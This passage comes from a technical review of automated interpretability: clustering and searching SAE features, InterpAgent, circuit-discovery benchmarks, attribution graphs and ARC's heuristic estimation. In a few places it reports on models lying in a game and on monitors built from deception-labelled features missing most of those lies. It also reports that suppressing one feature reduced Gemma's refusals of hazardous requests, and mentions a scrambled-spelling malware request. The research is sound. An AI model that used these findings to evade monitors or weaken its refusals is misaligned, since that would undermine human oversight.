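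The experts' own groups scored only 0.02 to 0.21. Some published groups may be looser than their names suggest, but the distance measure may also be flawed. Heads in different layers read different versions of the residual stream, so exchanging two heads that do the same job could still change the output. Conversely, exchanging two heads that barely affect the output would change little even if their jobs were unrelated.

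Still, in four of the five tasks, runs with higher swap scores tended to match the experts' groups more closely, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.74. In the fifth, which used Pythia-160M, the correlation was 0.03. Haklay and colleagues suggest running a system several times and using the score to choose among the results. This is sensible where the correlation is strong, but on the Pythia task it would have been little better than choosing at random.

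### How a neat grouping can mislead

Someone usually has to choose the number of groups, and the data may not determine it. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) clusters attention heads in two protein language models. One common rule, which looks for the point where adding groups stops making the clusters much tighter, favoured three groups in both models, but the silhouette score clearly supported three in only one. The researchers chose three after looking at the groups, because with only two, heads that track particular amino acids were merged with heads that attend to fixed positions. That choice was reasonable, but it means the result isn't independent evidence that there are three kinds of head.

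Some clustering algorithms don't need the number of groups to be set in advance. *DeAR* (2026) applies one, HDBSCAN, to text descriptions of attention heads in an image-and-text model and gets 12 groups, including location, animals and emotion. These algorithms have other settings, such as the minimum group size, and changing them can change the number of groups.

The clusters also depend on the inputs. *Pruning as a Lens* (2026) reports clusters of attention heads in a vision transformer on two image collections. When the heads were divided into three groups, one group on CIFAR-100 contained only heads from the last three layers, while the corresponding group on ImageNet contained heads from throughout the network. Neither grouping is wrong, but a label like "late-layer heads" would fit this group only on CIFAR-100.

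Labels can make this hard to notice. Even when Patel and colleagues tested random groups, a judge using the groups' descriptions picked the right feature 22.1% of the time, more than twice the rate of guessing. A plausible name is therefore weak evidence that a group is meaningful, unless random groups of the same size get clearly worse results.

Interventions also need a control, since changing any set of influential features is likely to alter the answer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a suitable one. The researchers suppress the features grouped under one concept, such as Texas, and amplify those grouped under another. They then repeat the intervention on features that have the same total influence but were chosen without regard to concept. If the second set changes the answer just as well, grouping the features by concept has added nothing.

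## Retrieval: finding the features that bear on a question

Grouping features shortens a catalogue, but a person who wants to know whether a model represents deception, or why it got a sum wrong, still has to find the relevant entries. A program can find them by searching the written descriptions, matching units to a concept directly, or comparing the model's activations on two sets of prompts.

### Searching stored descriptions

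People can search about 50 million features and other directions on Neuronpedia, each with its own record. For example, the record for feature 3423 in layer 10 of Gemma 2B includes the label "references to scripture and religious texts", which GPT-4o-mini wrote.

To search by meaning, a program compares the query with every label, using the same kind of text embeddings as embedding scoring, and returns the features whose labels are most similar to the query. A search for "passages from the Bible" should find feature 3423, even though the query and the label have no words in common. The search is fast because the target model doesn't have to run, but the results depend entirely on the labels.

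Neuronpedia's other kind of search uses activations instead of labels. The user enters text, the target model runs on it, and the site lists the features with the highest activations. *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) describes a version that shows the top features for each token. In the demonstration, the text is about the Magna Carta, and the feature active on the most tokens (14) is labeled "historical references".

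Features that are active on almost everything can crowd out the informative ones, so users can hide any feature above a chosen frequency. A strict limit can also hide the feature they are looking for. To find a feature for words beginning with "z", Lin had to raise the limit, because such a feature is active in more texts than one for "zebra". The feature then activated on all 427 z-words from a Scrabble list. This shows excellent recall but doesn't measure precision, since the list contained only z-words.

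Lin notes that the token search covers only one SAE at a time, so the user already needs some idea of which layer to search.

### Matching neurons to concepts

For image models, a program can compare neurons with concepts without first writing a description. This relies on models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar lists of numbers, so a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" lie close together in a shared space.

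Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used this space to label neurons in three steps. They first computed how well each of N images matched each of M words:

P(i, j) = (CLIP's list for image i) · (CLIP's list for word j)

They then recorded the neuron's average activation on every image, which gave a list of N numbers, and chose the word whose column in P was most similar to that list. Cosine similarity worked poorly, probably because it gave too much weight to images that barely activated the neuron. The best measure gave most weight to strongly activating images and penalised words that fitted images in general.

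CLIP-Dissect labelled the neurons in five layers of an image classifier in four minutes, choosing from the 20,000 most common English words. The correct label is known for output neurons, since each stands for one class. On 267 output neurons in a scene classifier, CLIP-Dissect got 58% exactly right, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. CLIP-Dissect's labels were a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. The same scores can be used to search for a word by ranking the neurons on how well they match it.

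Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, went further and gave each neuron its own position in the shared space. Their program, SemanticLens, takes about 30 images that activate the neuron most, crops each to the part that matters, converts the crops with a CLIP-like model and averages the results. If ϑ is that average and s is cosine similarity, the search returns the neurons with the highest values of

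s(query, ϑ) − s(empty query, ϑ)

Subtracting the second term removes similarity unrelated to the concept. The query can be text or an image. Because ϑ comes from the top-activating images, it can miss what the neuron does at lower activations, and for a polysemantic neuron the average may lie between several concepts.

Searching an ImageNet classifier for "person" turned up one neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin. The classifier also used the dark-skin neuron to recognise steel drums. A search for "watermark" found neurons for watermarks and other text laid over pictures. Earlier researchers had discovered these neurons more or less by chance.

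### Auditing a classifier against a list

A search finds only the concepts that somebody thinks to look for. SemanticLens partly gets around this by comparing all the neurons that matter for a class with a list of valid concepts and a list of spurious ones. For "ox", the valid list included curved horns and a wide muzzle. A person then inspects the neurons that match neither list. In the ox example, neurons that matched none of the expected concepts responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appear in ImageNet's pictures of oxen.

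Dreyer and colleagues then generated images without oxen to see whether these associations affected the output. The classifier's "ox" score easily separated real ox images from images with only an Indian person, only a palm tree or only a cart, with an AUC above 0.98. For images containing all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers more than half the time.

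In an audit of 26 more classes, the model relied partly on spurious or background features for every class, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". The standard is strict, since one such neuron is enough for a class to fail. The importance scores are also estimates, not measurements from interventions. Still, the ox images show that some of these associations can change the model's answer.

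The researchers also audited a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. They found neurons for red skin and blue plasters that counted strongly towards "not melanoma", and neurons for rulers that counted slightly more towards melanoma. Removing the 40 of the layer's 512 neurons that they had linked to such artefacts slightly improved accuracy on clean images, but adding a red tint still reduced accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%. The model became much less sensitive to the artefacts only when the researchers retrained it with the affected photographs removed and artefacts pasted onto others at random. The search had correctly identified the artefacts and the training images they came from, but not everything in the network that depended on them.

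### Comparing two sets of prompts

The third approach needs no stored labels. A researcher collects prompts that involve the concept and prompts that don't, then looks for features that respond differently to the two sets. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, a system that automates this. A supervising language model passes requests such as "find features selective for Spanish text" to one agent that finds features and another that describes them.

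The finder starts with prompts labelled by group, such as 500 in each of several languages. It builds a matrix with a row for each prompt and a column for each feature. Each entry summarises one feature's activation on one prompt, for example by averaging over the last few tokens. The finder then rescales each row and takes logarithms, because a few activations are far larger than the rest.

Next, it compresses each row to at most 200 numbers, connects each prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours, and divides the resulting graph into groups. This tests whether the target model's activations separate the prompts by language. The groups are a poor substitute for labels. On 20 languages, their agreement with the true languages scored 0.315, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.118 for k-means. In a smaller test with 17 languages and 200 prompts per language, the default settings scored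 0.024 and produced 271 groups.

The program then uses the Wilcoxon rank-sum test to compare each feature's activations on one labelled group of prompts with its activations on all the other prompts. Suppose a feature has activations of 9, 6 and 2 on three Spanish prompts, and 3, 0 and 0 on three others. There are nine ways to pair a Spanish prompt with another prompt, and the Spanish one has the higher activation in eight. If language made no difference, the expected number would be 4.5. The test uses only the order of the activations, so changing the 9 to 900 would not affect the result. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups didn't differ.

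### What 16,384 tests find by chance

The Gemma SAE that contains feature 3423 has 16,384 features. If none of them had anything to do with Spanish, testing each one at the usual threshold of p < 0.05 would still produce about

16,384 × 0.05 ≈ 819

false hits. The number would be somewhat lower in practice, since a feature that is inactive on every prompt can't produce one. Now suppose 200 features really do respond to Spanish and the test finds them all. The other 16,184 would add about 809 false hits, so four in five features on the list would be wrong.

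InterpAgent uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to prevent this. With m features, the program sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p(k) ≤ (k / m) × q

The method keeps the first k features. InterpAgent sets q, the share of false hits the researcher will accept on average, at 0.001. If 200 features pass, the threshold is about 0.000012 instead of 0.05.

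With hundreds of prompts, even a tiny difference can pass such a test. The program therefore also requires a minimum effect size, Cohen's d:

d = (average in the group − average elsewhere) / (pooled standard deviation)

To pass, a feature needs a d above 0.3 and a minimum ratio between the two averages. These filters remove chance results and trivial differences, but they can't correct a badly chosen comparison. If the Spanish prompts mention food more often than the others, food features will pass because their averages really do differ.

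A language model judge then screens the candidates for relevance and rejects nearly all of them.

| Language family | Share kept by the judge | Number kept | Candidates after the statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semitic | 0.2% | 6 | 3,394 |
| East Asian | 0.6% | 7 | 1,182 |
| Romance | 0.7% | 18 | 2,453 |
| Slavic | 1.4% | 8 | 571 |
| Germanic | 4.0% | 30 | 753 |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando deliberately made the early stages permissive, so the final list depends heavily on the judge, which kept only 69 of 8,353 candidates. The surviving features activated more on text from their own language family than on random text, but this is weak confirmation because the program had selected them for much the same property.

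In earlier work, other researchers spent about a day tracing how a small transformer closes quotation marks in Python code, and identified four important neurons. InterpAgent compared prompts containing 16 kinds of Python syntax and found two of the four in under two minutes. It missed one because that neuron responds to both single and double quotation marks, and so didn't distinguish the categories. Finding the other required a measurement that InterpAgent didn't make.

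### Does refining the descriptions help?

The second agent tries to improve a feature's description. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs them through the target model, and revises the description based on the failures. Seven metrics, including detection, fuzzing and Cohen's d, then rank the original description against up to four revisions.

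| Explainer | Original ranked first | A revision ranked first | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.6% | 63.5% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 79.2% | 300 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.7% | 83.3% | 60 |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's results give little support to their conclusion that refinement consistently beats a single attempt. With four revisions and one original, choosing at random would pick a revision 80% of the time. Gemini's revisions won about that often. Claude's won for 50 of 60 features, when chance would give 48, and GPT-4o mini's original came first nearly twice as often as it would by chance. The agent also guides its revisions with the same seven metrics used to compare the descriptions, so even a much higher win rate could partly reflect descriptions tailored to the metrics. New texts and a different judge would make a fairer test.

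Individual cases support refinement more strongly. The stored label for feature 9004 in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B was about "knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting". The agent found that the feature responds to informal French in such discussions, so a search of the labels for "French" would probably have missed it. For another feature, the agent couldn't choose between code with equations and medical research, so it reported the feature as polysemantic. Refinement with GPT-4o mini costs about 0.6 cents per feature, compared with 0.02 cents for a single attempt.

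### Neurons brought up during a chat

All of these methods require the user to choose a query or a set of prompts. Transluce's Monitor is an assistant that shows relevant neurons while the user chats with a Llama model. It uses Choi and colleagues' neuron descriptions, shows neurons that influenced the model's reply, and groups those with similar descriptions. The user can then suppress or strengthen a group and see whether the answer changes.

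In the 2024 conference talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt described using Monitor to investigate why language models often say that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11. The "bible" neurons that Choi and colleagues found suggest one possible cause, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8.

A commenter on *Introducing Transluce*, the lab's launch announcement, had asked Llama how many "r"s are in "berry", and it answered zero. Monitor displayed groups of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, perhaps because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two.

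The user had tried and failed to debug letter-counting errors with SAEs before succeeding with Monitor, which is encouraging evidence that Monitor is useful. It is much weaker evidence that the concept of rupees caused the error. The question has only a few plausible answers, so almost any disturbance might have produced the right one. Suppressing equally influential neurons from unrelated groups across many such questions would show whether the currency neurons were special.

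### When the label is right but the feature is wrong

A feature's label can describe a topic accurately and still mislead someone who is looking for a behaviour. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) examined Gemma features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" on transcripts in which models lied during a game. Most of these features stayed inactive in most of the examples, and the only one that activated reliably was labelled "secrecy in interactions". The other labels may be accurate for texts about deception, but a model can lie without mentioning deception. A monitor built from the features with the most obvious labels would have missed most of the lies.

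Comparing prompts can lead to a similar mistake. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked features by how much more strongly they activated on reasoning than on other text, and kept the top 100 in each of 22 set-ups. They then took a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature and inserted them into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45–90% of the features, depending on the set-up. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. No feature met the researchers' deliberately strict definition of a reasoning feature.

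They also give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to favour cue words. Suppose reasoning text always contains a cue such as "wait", which has its own direction in the activations, while the rest of the reasoning varies across n other directions with a total strength of b. Each of those directions then has a strength of only about b/√n. The SAE's penalty λ removes anything weaker than λ/2, so it can keep the cue while losing most of the rest. The share of the variation that survives, measured by squared size, is at most

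√(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

If λ is half of b, this limit is 48% for 16 directions and 5% for 64. The calculation assumes an idealised SAE, but it fits the token-insertion results.

### Concepts with no feature to find

An empty search result is hard to interpret. In the ImageNet classifier, SemanticLens found no neuron for Angus or Hereford cattle, which Dreyer and colleagues took as a gap that more training images could fill. But the classifier might instead represent the breeds through combinations of neurons. SAEs trained with different seeds differ in the features they learn, so an SAE may also lack a feature for a concept that the model represents.

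The SAE's design can also affect whether a search finds a suitable feature. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) searched several SAEs for features that detect backtracking, where a writer reconsiders an earlier step. After words such as "wait" were removed, the features from two token-based SAEs detected fewer than 5% of backtracking passages, while a feature from an SAE trained on longer chunks of text detected 66%. Such misses also affect researchers who use SAE features to search training data.

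### Features that don't affect the answer

Even a feature that reliably tracks the right concept may have little effect on what the model writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured this for Gemma 2 models. They converted each feature's direction into vocabulary scores to get the 20 tokens it most promotes. They then amplified the feature while the model continued "In my experience," and calculated

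output score = change in (1 − r/V) × p

where r is the best rank reached by any of the 20 tokens, p is that token's probability and V is the size of the vocabulary.

Features rarely scored highly on both input and output. One feature in layer 8 activated strongly on "primary" but had an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it had no useful effect, and with enough amplification the model broke down and repeated "school". A feature in layer 22 promoted words for hair and had an output score of 0.81, although none of those words were among the tokens that activated it. Amplifying it produced coherent sentences about hair.

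Arad and colleagues then used the score to choose features for steering, which means changing activations to push the model's writing towards a concept. Removing features with low output scores raised the steering result from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in a later layer. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. The filter accounts for only part of the two- to threefold improvement the researchers report over earlier SAE results, because their unfiltered features already scored higher than those results. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the features with the highest statistical scores are often not the best for steering.

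Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested one feature that InterpAgent had retrieved by comparing hazardous prompts about explosives with harmless ones. When they suppressed the feature, Gemma became less likely to refuse a hazardous request, but still refused an unrelated illicit request and answered harmless questions normally. This is good evidence that the feature has a specific effect, though it comes from only a few prompts.

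Output scores measure only whether a feature promotes its own list of tokens, so they can't replace such tests. Features in the middle layers of Gemma tended to have low input and output scores. A search that filters by output score would discard these features, even though they may still influence the answer through later layers.

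## Fast estimates of which internal parts cause an output

Suppressing a feature shows whether it affects an answer, but a researcher who doesn't know which part to suppress would have to try them all. Exact patching takes a separate run of the target model for each part on each prompt. OpenAI's GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its attention heads and MLP layers, so testing each one on 1,000 prompts would take about 32 million runs.

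A connection, or edge, links one component to a later one that uses its output. Because the residual stream is a sum, a program can replace a head's contribution to one later component's input without changing its contribution to the others.

### Removing connections one at a time

Researchers used to trace circuits by hand, patching one part after another. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, a program that automates this search. The user supplies prompts that produce a behaviour, contrast prompts that don't, and a threshold τ. For example, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The contrast prompts use years ending in 01, so almost any continuation is valid.

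ACDC starts at the model's output and works backwards. At each component, it takes the incoming connections in turn and gives each one its value from the contrast prompt. It then measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from those of the full model, using the KL divergence D, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. ACDC removes the connection for good if

D(without the connection) − D(with it) < τ

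and keeps it otherwise. Connections that it has already removed stay removed during later tests.

On the year task, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and they covered all five types of component in the published circuit.

ACDC saves more of the researcher's time than the computer's, since it may still need a run for every connection. Its results also depended heavily on the contrast prompts and the output measure, and in one case on the order in which the program tried the connections. On two tiny transformers built to carry out known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with values from contrast inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

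### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching replaces the separate experiments with a calculation. If a is an activation in the normal (clean) run, a′ is its value on the contrast prompt and M is the output measure, then

estimated change in M = (a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a

The last factor is the gradient, the rate at which M changes when a changes slightly. One run on each prompt gives a and a′ for the whole model. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, then gives the gradients for every activation. Three passes therefore produce an estimate for every part, however many there are. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied this to connections. Its method, edge attribution patching (EAP), ranks the connections by the size of the estimate and keeps the top k.

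The estimate assumes that M changes at a constant rate from a to a′, and it can be badly wrong when the rate varies. Suppose M = ReLU(a − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Let a be 0 in the clean run and 3 in the patched run.

true change = ReLU(2) − ReLU(−1) = 2

estimated change = (3 − 0) × 0 = 0

The gradient at a = 0 is zero because M doesn't change until a passes 1. Attribution patching would therefore rank this activation last, although patching it has a large effect. In the opposite direction, from 3 to 0, the method would estimate a change of −3 when the true change is −2.

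Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient along the path between the two values. Here the gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so the average is ⅔ and the estimate is 3 × ⅔ = 2. In practice, a program samples only a few points. With five evenly spaced points (0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4), three of the gradients are 1, so the estimate is 3 × ⅗ = 1.8.

A real network offers more than one path to average over. One version, EAP-IG-inputs, gradually changes the lists of numbers for the input tokens from one prompt's to the other's. An activation deep in the model need not move in a straight line as this happens, so the average isn't guaranteed to equal the true effect. Another version, EAP-IG-activations, moves the activations themselves, one layer at a time, which takes more computation. These are the approximate costs for one pair of prompts on GPT-2 small,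 which has 12 layers:

| Method | Passes through the model |
|---|---|
| Exact patching of every connection | 32,000 |
| ACDC | Up to 32,000 |
| Attribution patching | 3 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, 5 steps | 5 forward, each with a backward pass |
| EAP-IG-activations, 5 steps | 60 forward, each with a backward pass |

The method can also fail with some output measures. The KL divergence that ACDC uses is at its minimum of zero in the clean run, so every gradient there is zero too. Syed and colleagues instead used measures such as the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one.

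### How close the estimates come

Syed and colleagues compared their estimates with exact patching on a small model that completes documentation for Python functions. The estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. Yet EAP recovered human-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Choosing the top connections only requires ranking them in roughly the right order. Running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining connections worked better than EAP alone.

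Agreement with a human-found circuit is a poor test, however. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) instead measures how well a circuit performs when everything outside it is patched. On the indirect-object task, in which the model has to choose Mary over John, the smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the published circuit's components recovered none of the behaviour. On the year task, the equivalent circuit recovered 51%.

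A single missing connection can break a circuit. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's 250-connection circuit overlapped more with the exact-patching circuit than the integrated-gradient circuit did, but performed much worse. It probably lacked the connection from the input to the first MLP.

Later work has reduced these errors without eliminating them. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, corrected two kinds of failure that cause attribution patching to miss important components, and gave a way to bound the probability that some remain undetected. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a correction for how the gradient changes. On the year task, attribution patching found 70.1% of the five most important heads without this correction and 83.2% with it, while integrated gradients found 73.0%. Uncorrected attribution patching also underestimated the effect of one head in the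 indirect-object circuit by a factor of 4.4.

### The MIB benchmark

For several years, researchers tested each new method on their own tasks with their own measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a common benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with four language models, fixed contrast prompts and a hidden test set. Its tasks are indirect objects, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. For each circuit, the benchmark calculates

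f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where m is the score of the right answer minus the score of the contrast prompt's answer, and "nothing" means that every connection has its contrast value. If m is 4 for the whole model, −2 for nothing and 2.5 for the circuit, f is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Mueller and colleagues call f faithfulness, but it only measures how much of the preference for the right answer survives. A circuit could score 1 and still reach the answer by a different route from the full model.

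The benchmark calculates f for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections and summarises the results in two ways. CPR is roughly the average of f over all sizes, and higher is better. CMD is roughly the average distance between f and 1, and lower is better. These are some of the CMD scores:

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
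|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

EAP-IG-inputs did best overall across both measures. Whole components did badly partly because including one component counts as including all of its outgoing connections.

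Exact patching did far worse than its approximations on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they ran it on fewer examples, since it was so slow. But exact patching is exact only for one connection at a time, and the effect of removing a thousand connections together need not equal the sum of their separate effects.

Later entries improved the scores, mostly by combining or filtering estimates. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging four methods raised CPR for indirect objects in GPT-2 small from 1.85, the score for EAP-IG-inputs, to 2.43. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) noticed that a connection can seem helpful on some examples and harmful on others, so they repeatedly resampled the training examples and dropped connections whose estimates kept changing sign.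 This gave very low CMD scores on most tasks, but 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama, where plain EAP scored 0.09.

The largest improvement came from learning the ranking directly. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives every part a score, picks a random number k at each training step, and mostly patches the parts outside the top k. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer. The method's average CPR on the hidden test set was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

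A CPR of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer several times more strongly than the full model does. Arora and colleagues point out that CPR has no upper limit, so overshooting at one circuit size can hide failure at another. CPR also gives so much weight to large circuits that a random ranking scores about 0.25. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that their own method beat the published Matryoshka circuits on CMD, which penalises overshooting. The 5.6 is good evidence that Matryoshka attribution finds parts that promote the right answer, but much weaker evidence that its circuits reproduce what the model does.

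### Parts that cover for each other

Backup heads can distort a ranking of parts even when the estimate of each part's separate effect is perfect. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, the main heads copy the right name to the output, and the backup heads take over if the main heads fail. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the main heads scored only 0.14 under ordinary patching, while the backups scored 0.74.

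The researchers compare this to two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later if hers hadn't. To see the effect of Suzy's throw, we have to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit. Similarly, the researchers patched some heads while keeping later ones at their normal values, so that the later heads couldn't compensate. The main heads then scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

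Nobody knows in advance which heads to hold fixed, and there are too many combinations to test them all. The program samples sets of heads, patches each set together, and learns to favour the sets that do the most damage when patched. It starts with large sets, which are more likely to include both a head and its backup, and gradually shrinks them. On five tasks in three models, the resulting circuits were more necessary to the task than those from EAP, its integrated-gradient version or Matryoshka attribution. Removing them also did less damage to other tasks, relative to the damage to the target task. Checking other tasks matters because removing a general-purpose head would harm almost any behaviour.

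### How the contrast prompt defines the question

As with ordinary patching, the choice of contrast prompt affects what a fast method finds. In the indirect-object task, a researcher could swap the roles of Mary and John or replace one of the names with a random one. Mueller and colleagues note that using a random name tests how the model prefers the right name to one that wasn't in the sentence. A head that only detects which names have appeared could explain that preference, but not a preference between Mary and John.

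The benchmark doesn't remove this dependence. Circuits found with MIB's contrast prompts scored better than circuits found by replacing activations with averages, but the scoring used those same contrast prompts. An automated system should report its contrast prompts along with the circuit, and a circuit that holds up across several reasonable contrasts deserves more trust.

### Attribution graphs

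The circuits so far consist mostly of attention heads and whole MLP layers, which are too large to describe in a phrase. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's answer to a single prompt through much smaller features, producing an attribution graph.

The first step is to train a replacement for the target model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs an activation, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a small number of active features. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features. With its MLPs replaced, that model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was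 wrong or very confident.

That is too inaccurate for studying a particular answer, so the program builds a version for one prompt. This version fixes the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values in the original run, and adds an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's. It reproduces the original output exactly, but only because of the error terms.

With those values fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

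edge = (activation of the earlier feature) × (weight from the earlier feature to the later one)

If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, it adds 2 to the Texas feature's input. All the incoming edges add up to the feature's total input, so this step avoids the error in the ReLU example. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method cannot trace their causes.

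Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the program removes those with little influence on the answer. It takes the absolute value of each edge and rescales the edges entering each node to add up to 1. If A is the resulting table, the influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A feature that supplies half the input of a second feature, which supplies 40% of the answer's input, has an influence of 0.2 by that path. Pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%.

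For example, a graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku computing 36 + 59 showed one path that estimated the size of the answer and another that calculated its final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The researchers tested this on the original model by reversing the features for the final 6. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed, as the graph implied.

Such tests are necessary because the replacement might reach the same answer in a different way. Across many pairs of features, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much removing the earlier feature changed the later one. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after an intervention, but errors grew in later layers.

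The researchers say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. Sometimes error terms make up much of a graph. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask Claude for malware, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph couldn't show what had led Claude to refuse.

Fixing the attention patterns causes another kind of failure. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. Neuronpedia now supports graphs from the group OpenMOSS that include features for attention as well as MLPs, but only for the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

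### Reading the graphs automatically

Ameisen and colleagues grouped the nodes of their pruned graphs by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough. Programs that group features by their descriptions or effects have since made it practical to search many graphs. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each graph was. People then read the top ten and found two worth presenting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". This suggests the model was planning ahead, but the researchers don't report intervening on the river features to confirm it.

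ADAG, from Arora and colleagues, also generates descriptions of the groups. On questions about state capitals, its descriptions predicted which input words mattered to a group about as well as human labels did (correlations of 0.77 and 0.78). ADAG's descriptions were better than the human labels at predicting the group's effect on the output (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison somewhat favours ADAG, because it generated several candidate descriptions and kept the highest-scoring one.

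*Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, uses a group of agents that follow a graph's connections to answer questions such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. The agents are still limited to what the graph contains, so answering a question about the Aunt Sally sentence would require a graph that includes attention.

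## Estimating behaviour from the weights by heuristic argument

Circuits and attribution graphs describe what a model does on prompts that somebody has chosen. They don't show how often the model would do something harmful across all the inputs it might receive. The usual way to find out is to run it on random inputs and count, but this works badly for rare outputs. If an output has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in N runs is

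1 − (1 − p)^N

An output with a probability of one in a million has a 95% chance of appearing at least once only after about 3 million runs. Even then, seeing it once or twice gives only a rough estimate of its probability.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, wants to replace the counting with a calculation over the network's weights. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC explains that the calculation would use an explanation of the network's structure written in a formal language. ARC wants this explanation to be complete, but it could be as large as the network and just as hard to read, because only a program has to use it. Most interpretability researchers instead want a partial explanation that a person can understand.

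### The presumption of independence

A network has far too many possible inputs for a program to add up its behaviour on all of them, so the calculation needs a shortcut. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from one that mathematicians already use informally. For two uncertain quantities X and Y, the average of their product is

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

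where E stands for an average and Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two quantities rise and fall together. The presumption of independence sets the covariance to zero until somebody gives a reason to think otherwise. The estimate then changes to include it.

Suppose two safety filters each miss 10% of harmful outputs. If their misses are independent, 1% of harmful outputs (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. But if both filters look for the same clue and so miss the same outputs, the figure is 10%. An estimate that assumes independence is then ten times too low until someone points out the shared clue, which adds a covariance of 0.09 and raises the estimate to 0.1.

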